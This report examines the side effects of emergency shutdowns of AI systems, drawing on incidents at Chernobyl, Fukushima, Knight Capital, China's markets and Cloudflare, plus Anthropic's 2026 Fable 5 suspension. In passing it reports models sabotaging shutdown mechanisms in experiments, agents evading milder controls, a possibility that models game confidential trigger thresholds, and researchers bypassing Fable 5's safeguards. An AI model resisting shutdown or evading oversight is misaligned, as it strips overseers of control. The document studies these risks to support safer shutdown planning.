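# Estimating and testing the side effects of an emergency AI shutdown before it is needed

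## Emergency measures against AI systems and what they can disrupt

An emergency measure is any action that someone takes at short notice to stop or limit an AI system they believe to be dangerous. It can be as mild as slowing the system down or as drastic as cutting off electricity to a region. People, software and machinery may depend on the system, or share its servers, networks and power, so the measure can itself cause harm. A side effect is any consequence of the measure other than stopping the danger.

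Suppose a company lets an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools, such as email or a payment service, rather than only producing text) pay its suppliers. The agent sends a payment instruction to another system. A minute later an employee notices a problem and stops the agent, but the payment still goes through. An opinion piece in Gulf News described a similar hypothetical case and pointed out that the business would still have to find out whether the payment was pending, completed or possible to stop.

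In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) explains why halting an AI agent at one place can leave its activity going at another. The model only produces output, and a separate program, which holds the accounts and passwords, turns that output into action. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the program's links to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If the provider stops the model, instructions already sent may still take effect. If the cloud operator shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere.

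### The measures, in order of reach

| Measure | What it does | Who can carry it out | What its speed depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Slows the rate at which the system acts or answers | Developer, or the deployer (the organisation using the system) | Whether a rate limiter is already in place |
| Disable one capability | Removes a tool, or blocks one kind of request | Deployer for a tool, model provider for a kind of request | How long the change takes to reach every running copy |
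| Revoke credentials | Cancels the passwords and digital keys that open accounts to the agent | Deployer, or the service that issued them | Whether anyone has a full list, and how soon each service rechecks |
| Suspend | Withdraws a model or service from some or all users, with the option of switching it back on | Model provider or deployer | Who has to approve |
| Roll back | Replaces the running model with an earlier version | Model provider | Whether the earlier version is ready to run |
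| Isolate | Cuts network links, credentials or tools while the system may keep running | Deployer or cloud operator | Whether the operator knows all the links |
| Shut a data centre | Stops everything running on the site | Data-centre operator | Whether the shutdown is orderly or a plain power cut |
| Cut regional power or networks | Stops everything that needs them | Utilities and network operators, with political authorisation | Authorisation and coordination |

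Measured shutdown times are hard to find. Gulf News reports an OpenAI rule that staff should pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they establish, within 30 minutes of being paged, that the alert is false. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its Fable model after a government demand in June 2026. Both figures are deadlines for people, not measurements of how fast the off switch itself works. Under Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, as Perez describes it, developers state how long a rollback or a switched-off feature takes to reach all endpoints, which is closer to what a planner needs.

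*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to build a graduated range of interventions, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination, and to keep the controls outside the agent's own reasoning loop. Agents can get around the milder measures. If a deployer removes one tool, for example, the agent's program may retry, pick a substitute or route the task through another channel. Revoking credentials is more reliable in one respect, because the program is conventional software and can't use an account with a cancelled password, whatever the model produces. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. On isolation, Gulf News reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that operators may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models,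 because ending the agent's own processes may not be enough. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, that advice, dated 20 August 2026, is interim and formal guidance will replace it.

Under the centre's earlier guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, teams should decide before deployment who can stop an agent. With control split among a model provider, a deployer and a cloud operator, this may well be three people at three companies, so someone needs to have their contact details.

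The technical means for an emergency shutdown largely exist at the data-centre level. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded controls at that level, such as kill-switches for chips, as facing no technological hurdles. They gave controls built into the chips their lowest grade, for technology without a working prototype. They were mainly assessing tools for a planned halt, and their grades cover whether a tool can work, not whose other workloads run on the same machines. Some proposals go beyond cutting regional power and networks to a global internet shutdown or a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

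### Three classes, and two ways of acting

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) presents a framework that sorts containment measures by how much critical infrastructure they affect. The framework addresses loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

- Class 0 covers targeted measures that disrupt at most a single data centre, such as closer monitoring, sandboxing (confining the system to a restricted environment) and isolation.
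- Class 1 brings substantial restrictions on infrastructure: shutting compute clusters or cloud regions, splitting or cutting networks, disabling autonomous robots.
- Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and production. Gruetzemacher expects it to affect billions of people through disrupted medical, food and water supply.

Under this scheme, nearly everything in the table above is Class 0. The classes are based on the infrastructure affected and don't account for how much people depend on it, which is a weakness when planning for side effects. Suspending a model that hospitals use all day would be Class 0, but it could hurt more people than cutting off a little-used cloud region, which would be Class 1.

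He also proposes choosing a class of containment that would cause damage of the same order of magnitude as the damage from the incident. The rule is sensible, but nobody can apply it without an estimate of the containment damage, and he supplies no figures.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers from deliberate escalation. A circuit breaker is automatic, set up in advance, and quick to reset. He recommends it for accidents in which many systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and separating them ends the trouble. Examples include the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall rapidly and the automatic rapid shutdown of nuclear reactors. Escalation suits an adversary, an AI system that works against the response and adapts to it. People at progressively higher levels authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat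 is gone.

Breakers and escalation carry different risks of side effects. A breaker trips without anyone weighing the side effects at that moment, so whoever sets the threshold has to weigh them beforehand. A badly set breaker will also produce false activations, which are emergency measures triggered when there is no danger. For that reason, Gruetzemacher thinks breakers are generally unsuited to Class 2. Escalation leaves room for judgement, but the disruption lasts as long as verification does, and verifying that a hidden adversary has gone could take a long time.

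Automatic circuit breakers are not cleanly separate from measures that officials order. Gruetzemacher's list of circuit breakers includes a regulator's authority to order emergency shutdowns across sectors, which officials would have to decide to use. He also concedes that he has not worked out how responders would initially tell an accident from an adversary's action. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so there is no agreed value at which to set a breaker.

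### Kinds of side effect

The most obvious disruption is lost service, when people or machines that were using the system no longer can. It can extend to work unrelated to the danger. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) notes that when records of the tasks of an agent under test are incomplete, operators struggle to stop only the affected work and may interrupt unrelated tasks.

Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task can leave its actions half-finished. If an agent has changed a supplier's bank details in the accounts system but not yet in the payment system, the two records won't match, and perhaps nobody will notice until the next payment run.

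Shutting down a system creates a physical hazard when that system was keeping something dangerous under control. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and stopping it abruptly can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. An AI system that sends commands to industrial controllers could create the same problem if it stopped sending them.

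An emergency measure can also overload the fallback, which is whatever users or machines do instead when the system is unavailable. Suppose a bank suspends an AI system that answers nine in ten customer enquiries, and sends everyone to the telephone line that handled the tenth. The line now gets ten times its usual calls. These numbers are invented, but the more work a system has taken over, the worse this ratio gets. A second copy of the same model would keep up with the enquiries, but it might also continue the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore ask that fallback capacity be sufficiently independent of the failure it covers.

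A stop can also provoke a reaction. Lu describes a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent sets off the task. Models may also resist being stopped. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish an assigned task. Those set-ups were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown roughly 16% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any misbehaviour in the benchmark. No one has base rates from real use. People react as well. Perez cites an official investigation into an uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station in 2013. Staff who lose an AI tool they rely on may switch to one that nobody has vetted.

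Cutting power can destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened, and this is easy to overlook in a hurry. Without the logs, it may be impossible to establish whether the danger was real or the measure was a false activation.

The last problem can arise on restart, when saved instructions, scheduled tasks or altered settings can set the unwanted work going again. Lu therefore wants operators to check the configuration and any stored state they plan to reuse before they restart. The risk is greater with an adversarial system. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders relax containment before they have eliminated the threat, they will be back where they started.

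### Why "off" is not always a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system and everything it was controlling cause no further harm. Switching a system off puts it in a safe state only if nothing depended on it running. The EU's AI Act requires that certain high-risk systems be able to halt in a safe state but, as Perez observes, does not define a safe state or specify how a system should reach one.

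Engineers in older industries deliberately design systems to have a safe state. Process plants, for example, are commonly designed so that losing power or signal drives the process towards a safe condition, which is why cutting the power there is safe. Machinery standards also distinguish between removing power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before removing power.

Lu describes how a controlled stop of an agent might work. The shutdown controller works from a record of everything the agent has started or delegated. It cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. If another program is set to act when the agent's signal stops, the controller has to disarm that program before stopping the agent. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. An independent verifier then checks what is still running.

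These steps take time, and the dangerous system may be doing harm meanwhile. When unsafe activity requires an immediate stop, Lu proposes stopping the system first and verifying afterwards. Replacing the system is a harder problem. If a handover takes an hour, someone has to choose between running the dangerous agent for another hour and having no service for that hour, and it would be better to consider beforehand which is worse.

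Gruetzemacher's rule that a compromised circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected has the same problem. The rule is hard to fault for a chatbot, but disconnecting a system that is balancing an electricity grid is safe only if something else takes over the balancing immediately.

### Whether it stops the danger, and what else it does

People often confuse the harm that an emergency stop fails to prevent with the harm it causes. A harm is a side effect of the stop only if it would not have occurred had nobody acted. In the payment case, the payment that went through was not a side effect, because it would have gone through anyway, but it does mark the limit of what the stop achieved. Suppose the agent was also due to pay forty other invoices that afternoon, and to record the payment it had just sent so that nobody would send it twice. The forty late payments and the duplicate payment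 would then be side effects, because stopping the agent caused them.

A more disruptive measure isn't necessarily more effective at stopping an AI system. Revoking one credential may end a danger with almost no disruption. Cutting networks across a region may disrupt millions of people and still miss the system. Gruetzemacher points out that Class 1 measures assume an AI system that depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, but a sophisticated adversary may have spread to consumer devices.

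To find out whether a measure stopped the danger, a tester examines the system and whatever it set in motion. Finding out what else the measure did requires examining the people and machines that relied on the system, many of them outside the company that ran it. Lu's verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and leftover access permissions, so it could confirm that the payment agent had stopped completely without detecting that the forty suppliers were still waiting for their money.

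## What emergency interventions have cost in other fields

Emergency stops of AI systems are recent, so the best-documented side effects come from older fields. Reactor operators, governments, stockbrokers, market regulators and internet companies have all taken emergency measures that did harm, and in some cases investigators reconstructed the sequence of events to the second.

### Chernobyl, 1986: a shutdown that raised the power

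On 26 April 1986 an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, concluded that the shutdown itself had probably contributed decisively to the accident.

The fault was in the control rods. Operators slowed this type of reactor, the RBMK, by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core from above. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced the water below it, so the bottom of the core briefly absorbed fewer neutrons and the chain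 reaction there sped up. Engineers call this a positive scram (a scram is a rapid emergency shutdown). The size of the effect depended on the state of the reactor, including how power was distributed through the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds, which left time for the reaction to speed up before the rods slowed it.

Engineers had already measured this effect in late 1983, during the first start-ups of Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, reports that people proposed redesigning the rods, reanalysing accident conditions using the rods' measured behaviour, and meanwhile limiting how many rods could be fully withdrawn. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would impose such limits, but he never did. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would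 never occur. The commission calculated that even under the limit he suggested, an emergency signal could still have sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. That limit allowed 150 rods to be fully withdrawn and required the others to sit at least half a metre inside the core.

The conditions occurred during a test of a different emergency measure. The designers intended the turbine to keep the cooling pumps going for a while as it ran down after a total power loss. The plant had put Unit 4 into service in December 1983 without testing this, and later trials had not established whether it worked. On the night of the accident the operators couldn't reach the planned 700 megawatts, so they changed the test and went ahead at 200, with almost all the rods withdrawn. Calculations after the accident showed a reserve equivalent to 8 control rods in the core, when the required minimum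 was 15. The test began at 01:23:04 and the operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40. Alarms for fast-rising power came three seconds later, and a signal that a fuel channel had ruptured came six seconds after that. The control engineer wrote in the log that the rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

The advisory group doubted that anyone would ever establish the exact trigger. Extra steam also sped up the reaction in this reactor, and more steam was forming as the pumps slowed, so the power might have surged out of control even if nobody had pressed the button. But the group withdrew its 1986 judgement that an automatic trip, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor. It now thought the trip might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner, since a trip inserts the same rods.

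A test had shown the effect in the same reactor almost two and a half years before the accident. Nobody required a repair as a condition of keeping the reactor running, and the staff never learned what the result meant for them. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced a set of fixes, which included keeping the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers later installed emergency rods that go in fully within 2.5 seconds.

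### Fukushima, 2011: when moving people is the danger

The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011 shut down automatically, as designed, when the earthquake struck. The shutdown did not make the plant safe, because radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, which still needed cooling. The tsunami then knocked out the cooling, and three cores melted. Within about a day, the Japanese government had widened the evacuation zone around the plant from a radius of 3 kilometres to 10 and then 20.

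Several hospitals and many care homes were inside that area. Buses carried bedridden patients for hours, often without medical staff, to places that could not treat them. Japan's parliamentary investigation counted 60 patients who died that March from complications of the evacuation. Doctors who worked in the response attributed such deaths to cold, dehydration and interrupted treatment of existing illness.

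Later deaths are harder to attribute. Japanese authorities certify a death as disaster-related when the disaster caused it indirectly, for example through exhaustion in a shelter or the loss of regular care. Fukushima prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 of these deaths, while the earthquake and tsunami directly killed roughly 1,600 people there. The larger figure isn't a death toll for the evacuation order, because it also covers people whose homes the tsunami destroyed, and there is no comparison group of similar people who stayed put. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. That doesn't prove the order was wrong, since evacuation is one of the reasons doses stayed low, and on 12 March nobody knew how much radioactive material would escape.

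The hospital deaths were more foreseeable. Japanese planners had prepared for an emergency zone of about 10 kilometres, and they could have used a paper exercise to count the bedridden patients, the suitable vehicles and the beds available at the destination, without moving any patients.

In radiation protection, any decision that alters people's exposure should do more good than harm, according to the 2007 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations are the basis for most national rules. The ICRP calls this principle justification. A second principle, optimisation, is to choose the justified option, scale and duration that leave people best off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has built both principles into its requirements for nuclear emergencies.

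When planners apply the rule to an evacuation, they compare the radiation harm that leaving would avert with the harm that leaving would cause. The result can differ between neighbours who would receive the same dose if they stayed. A week away does little harm to a healthy family, but a patient on a ventilator may die on the way. Planners can therefore justify evacuating a town while keeping its hospital sealed and running, with staff and supplies, until proper transport arrives.

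Planners do most of this comparison in advance, because responders can't work through it for the first time during an emergency. Under the IAEA's generic criteria, responders take urgent protective action, such as evacuation or sheltering, if people would otherwise receive 100 millisieverts in the first seven days. (Most people receive a radiation dose of a few millisieverts a year from natural sources.) Planners convert that 100-millisievert criterion into an instrument reading, called an operational intervention level. The agency's default for urgent action is 1 millisievert per hour, measured one metre above contaminated ground. Conditions inside the plant, such as loss of core cooling, can also trigger action before any radioactive material has escaped.

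The ICRP's rule is stricter than Gruetzemacher's order-of-magnitude test, which is based on the size of the incident rather than on how much of the harm the action would avert. Cutting a region's network to stop an AI system that has already copied itself elsewhere could pass his test but would fail the ICRP's.

### Knight Capital, 2012: removing the code that worked

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital accumulated billions of dollars of unwanted shares in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million on them. Part of its emergency response made the problem worse. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's announcement (2013).

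Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router that reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the installation.

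When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted what it had already bought or sold. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the router was still trading. At one point they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a standard response when something goes wrong on the day new code goes live, but here the previous version contained the fault. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so those servers now ran Power Peg as well.

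The SEC doesn't divide the loss into what came before the rollback and what came after, so nobody can say how much of the $460 million was strictly a side effect. Other investors also bore some of the harm. They bought and sold 37 stocks at prices that had moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter.

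Testing the rollback would have meant removing the new code from one server and watching what that server sent out. Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, which left little time for a test and is a reason to have run one beforehand, on an ordinary day with the router disconnected from the market. Knight could also have cut the router off from the exchanges altogether, and the SEC faulted the firm for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do so. Customers' orders would have gone unfilled for a time, but that side effect would have been far smaller than the rollback's.

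A rehearsal can also do damage. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test using made-up market data. On Monday morning one trading desk's system was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight's remedies dealt with that system, but it didn't consider more broadly whether it had enough controls to stop erroneous orders.

### China, January 2016: a threshold that people could see coming

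China's exchanges introduced a circuit breaker for the whole stock market on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in a day in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day. Wenhui Bao (2015) reported that the exchanges had planned a 30-minute halt for the 5% threshold but halved it after investors found that too long. Some people in the market had questioned the need for a breaker when China already limited how far any single share could move in a day. Deng Ge, spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission, answered that such mechanisms develop gradually, through experience.

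China's stock market circuit breaker was triggered twice on its first trading day, 4 January 2016. The index was down 5% at 13:12, and trading stopped until 13:27, according to the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX) notice *關於實施指數熔斷的公告* (2016). The fall reached 7% at 13:33 and the market closed, according to a second HKEX notice. The regulator defended the breaker the next morning in a statement printed in full in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). It said the halt had some cooling effect and acknowledged that China had no previous experience with the mechanism.

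On 7 January the whole sequence took less than half an hour. Trading stopped at about 9:42 and resumed at 9:57, and the index hit the second threshold a minute or two later. The newspaper reporter Tang (2016) describes a magnet effect on both days, in which investors sold as a halt approached because they feared being unable to sell later, and their selling brought the halt closer. Trades continued while the index was being computed and the trading systems were being stopped, so the index had fallen slightly past each threshold, by 5.38% and 7.21%, when the two halts took effect.

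The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days. By then shares had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to the Bank of Finland's review, BOFIT (2016). In a statement quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), Deng said that the breaker's negative effects had outweighed its positive ones, but that it wasn't the main reason for the slump. The two claims are compatible, because share prices were falling anyway and only the extra selling caused by the breaker counts as a side effect.

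Researchers disagree about how much extra selling there was. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market with a breaker and found support for the model in market data. In the model, volatility rises sharply near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, but the breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. Li, Hou and Zhang (2021), in *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market*, found a significant downward pull in minute-by-minute Shanghai data, for both the index and individual shares. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied index futures and found more mixed results. Near a halt, neither volatility nor the chance of a fall changed much, but sudden price jumps became more likely.

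Before the launch, the exchanges could have replayed past prices to see how often the index would have crossed 5%, and how soon 7% would have followed. Analysts told Fortune that the levels were too low and too close together, and a replay would have been a good way to check. But it couldn't have revealed the magnet effect, because no trader in the old data was rushing to trade before a halt. Testing for that effect requires participants who know about the threshold and have something to lose.

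### Cloudflare, December 2025: a kill switch in a new place

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, filtering attacks and speeding up delivery. On 5 December 2025, the company used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool, and websites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it served returned error pages for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare published its own account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

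After researchers disclosed a serious weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, Cloudflare tried to protect its customers from attacks on it. The company's filter needed to examine larger chunks of incoming data to catch those attacks, and engineers rolled out that change gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that their testing tool couldn't handle the larger chunks. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to switch it off.

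For this they used a kill switch meant for disabling misbehaving filter rules. They had used it several times before and followed the written procedure. But the rule behind the testing tool was an "execute" rule, which triggers another set of rules, and nobody had ever applied the switch to a rule of that type. The switch skipped the rule, but the next piece of software tried to look up the rule's result, found nothing, and crashed. The bug had been in the code for years without being noticed. The instruction went out at 08:47 through a system that reaches every server within seconds, and by 08:48 the failure had reached its full extent.

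It took until 09:11 to reverse the change, although the reversal itself spread in about a minute. The switch's main appeal is speed, but people spent nearly all of the 25 minutes working out what had happened and acting on it.

Cloudflare had some warning, because an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November had also begun with a change that spread to the whole network at once. The company was already working on a way to prevent this but hadn't finished. It could have tested the switch with little effort by applying it to one "execute" rule on one test server that ran the older version of the software. Servers with the newer version, written in a stricter programming language, didn't have the error, so a trial on those alone would have been falsely reassuring.

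Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that a system built to improve reliability hurt Cloudflare in this outage. The same could happen with many protective tools. People trust kill switches but rarely use them, so the surrounding software seldom runs in the state the switch creates.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out the company's remedies. Changes to settings would go out in stages, with automatic reversal if errors appeared, as new software already did. Teams would test how each system behaves when the one next to it fails. The company would also make it easier for staff to get emergency access, because in both outages its own security checks had kept engineers from the tools they needed. Releasing changes in stages would make a kill switch slower. Cloudflare argues that it rarely needs near-instant changes. That's plausible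 for a web filter, but someone stopping a dangerous AI agent may need the change everywhere at once, and in that case the staged trial has to happen before the emergency.

### How often emergency stops go well

These cases are public because something went wrong. A stop that works usually leaves little to report. Cloudflare, for example, describes its earlier successful uses of the kill switch in a single sentence. Someone who looked only at the failures could conclude that emergency stops are dangerous.

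American nuclear reactors allow a fairer count, because their operators have to report every unplanned trip (an automatic or manual emergency shutdown) to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In recent years a fleet of more than ninety reactors has had several dozen trips a year, which is less than one per reactor. The NRC also keeps a separate count of trips with complications. For the most common type of reactor, operators classify a trip as complicated if control rods fail to go in, the turbine fails to stop, an emergency electrical supply loses power, emergency water injection starts, the steam generators lose their normal water supply, or the crew needs procedures beyond the usual one for a trip. Only a small minority of trips qualify, and most of those mean more work for the control room crew but no release of radiation.

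So a positive scram is very far from what usually happens when someone stops a reactor. One limit on applying these figures to other emergency measures is that the questions cover only the plant. A trip can also take a thousand megawatts off the grid without warning, and any problems this causes on the grid won't appear on the NRC's list.

The other is that operators have tripped reactors thousands of times over many years, on machines that change slowly, and each trip has been a live test whose results engineers could use. Most of the failures above came from measures without such a record. China's circuit breaker was in its first week, and Knight's rollback was improvised. Cloudflare's switch was familiar, but using it on an "execute" rule was new. Operators at Chernobyl had shut the reactor down before, but not with the core in that condition.

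A short record without serious trouble is weak evidence that an emergency measure is safe. If each use has a fixed chance $p$ of causing serious trouble, the chance of $n$ uses without any is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a $p$ of roughly $3/n$, the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably open. Thirty clean uses are therefore compatible with trouble one time in ten, and it takes three hundred to lower that limit to one in a hundred. Past uses count only if they resemble the next one, and when Cloudflare applied a kill switch to an "execute" rule, it had no earlier uses of that kind.

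The five cases therefore show ways an emergency measure can backfire, but not how often this happens. A planner can check whether a particular system could fail in the same ways.

### What carries over to AI systems

The most useful lesson for AI is that a measure that is harmless in one state can be harmful in another. Lowering the control rods was safe when most of them were already partly in the core. An AI provider that tests a suspension at night, with few users and no agents mid-task, learns little about suspending the same model on a weekday afternoon. Planners should identify the conditions that would make the side effects worst and test under those conditions, or in a simulation of them. Testing under the conditions in which someone would use the measure matters even more, because emergencies tend to involve heavy load and half-finished work.

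Knight's experience applies almost directly to AI companies, which also keep old versions, reuse settings and spread changes over many servers. An earlier model may be sound but now receive instructions or tools it was never tested with, because the programs around it have changed. Before relying on rollback as an emergency measure, a provider should run the old version with the programs, instructions and tools currently in use. If the cause of the problem is still unknown, disconnecting the model may be safer than rolling back.

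Chernobyl and, to a lesser extent, Cloudflare also show that people can find a problem and still be harmed by it. Before the Chernobyl accident, engineers had measured the defect and proposed remedies. If a drill finds that suspending an AI system leaves a hospital without a working fallback, someone needs a deadline for fixing the problem and the authority to restrict use of the system until it is fixed. Which services depend on a system, and how badly they suffer in an outage, can be studied empirically, as hospitals have done for their own computer failures.

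Fukushima's rule applies in principle to AI shutdowns, as does the advice to treat the most vulnerable users separately. The trigger levels are harder to copy. Planners could set a level of 100 millisieverts because they can measure radiation dose and have decades of data on how it affects people. The danger from an AI system has no comparable unit. A company can base a trigger on something it can observe, such as an agent using credentials it was never given, but nobody knows how much harm such an observation predicts. The company therefore has to set the level by judgement and should expect to revise it.

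The magnet effect applies only partly to AI shutdowns. Most chatbot users gain nothing by rushing to use it before a suspension. A business with a deadline might, if it knew that a suspension was likely, and a surge of last-minute tasks would leave more of them unfinished when the system stopped. Unlike a reactor core or a stock index, a capable AI model might also adapt its behavior to the threshold itself. If it could determine where the threshold lay, it might stay just below it or act before it was reached, which argues for keeping some triggers confidential. This is an inference from the market case, and the experiments on models that resist shutdown support it only indirectly.

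The reactor record may make AI stops look safer than they are. Reactor physics doesn't change, so old trips remain good evidence. AI test results go out of date much sooner, because providers replace models within months while users hand over new tasks and give up their old ways of working. But a provider can usually switch a suspended model back on, even if a rush of returning users then overloads it, whereas nobody could undo the explosion at Chernobyl.

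These examples don't justify hesitating once a danger is clear. Knight Capital's losses grew for 45 minutes while its staff looked for a precise remedy. A rule written beforehand about when to disconnect would have spared them the search.

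## What happened when AI systems were suspended or stopped

The best-documented emergency stop of an AI system occurred in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer in one evening.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

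The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic would need a licence before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The quotation is from a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, whose story News Times published as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

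Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign nationals living in the country without permanent residence, including some Anthropic employees. Lawyers disagree about whether answering a user's prompt transfers any technology.

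Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore it to a list of approved organisations, which Fortune describes as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A selective return was practical because the model's users were few and known by name. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The restriction lasted 18 days according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but the public went 19 days without Fable 5.

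### Why everyone lost access

The order concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone.

How far a suspension reaches depends on which models and groups of users the provider can switch off separately. Anthropic could keep Opus 4.8, its next strongest model, running, but it couldn't separate users by citizenship. An estimate of the side effects based on the order's wording would therefore have counted foreign users and missed everyone else who lost access. A provider can find out which separations it is able to make before an emergency, without suspending anything.

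Some of the people affected may not have known they were using Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for it in internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, particularly where software automatically adopts the newest model. A business with such software could have started depending on Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to.

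### What the order was meant to stop

Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, including several of its own older ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of them found the same weaknesses and could write the exploit code.

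If that's right, the suspension removed very little danger, since anyone could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether this was a false activation without seeing that evaluation.

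There is also no sign that officials estimated the side effects first. Kessler said that other government departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no forecast of what would happen to users. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four critics in the House noted that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on advanced models. Their twelve questions to Lutnick covered his evidence, his legal authority and the criteria for restoring access, but not the expected harm to users. Axios reported that Anthropic had a 90-minute deadline, which left it almost no time to estimate that harm either.

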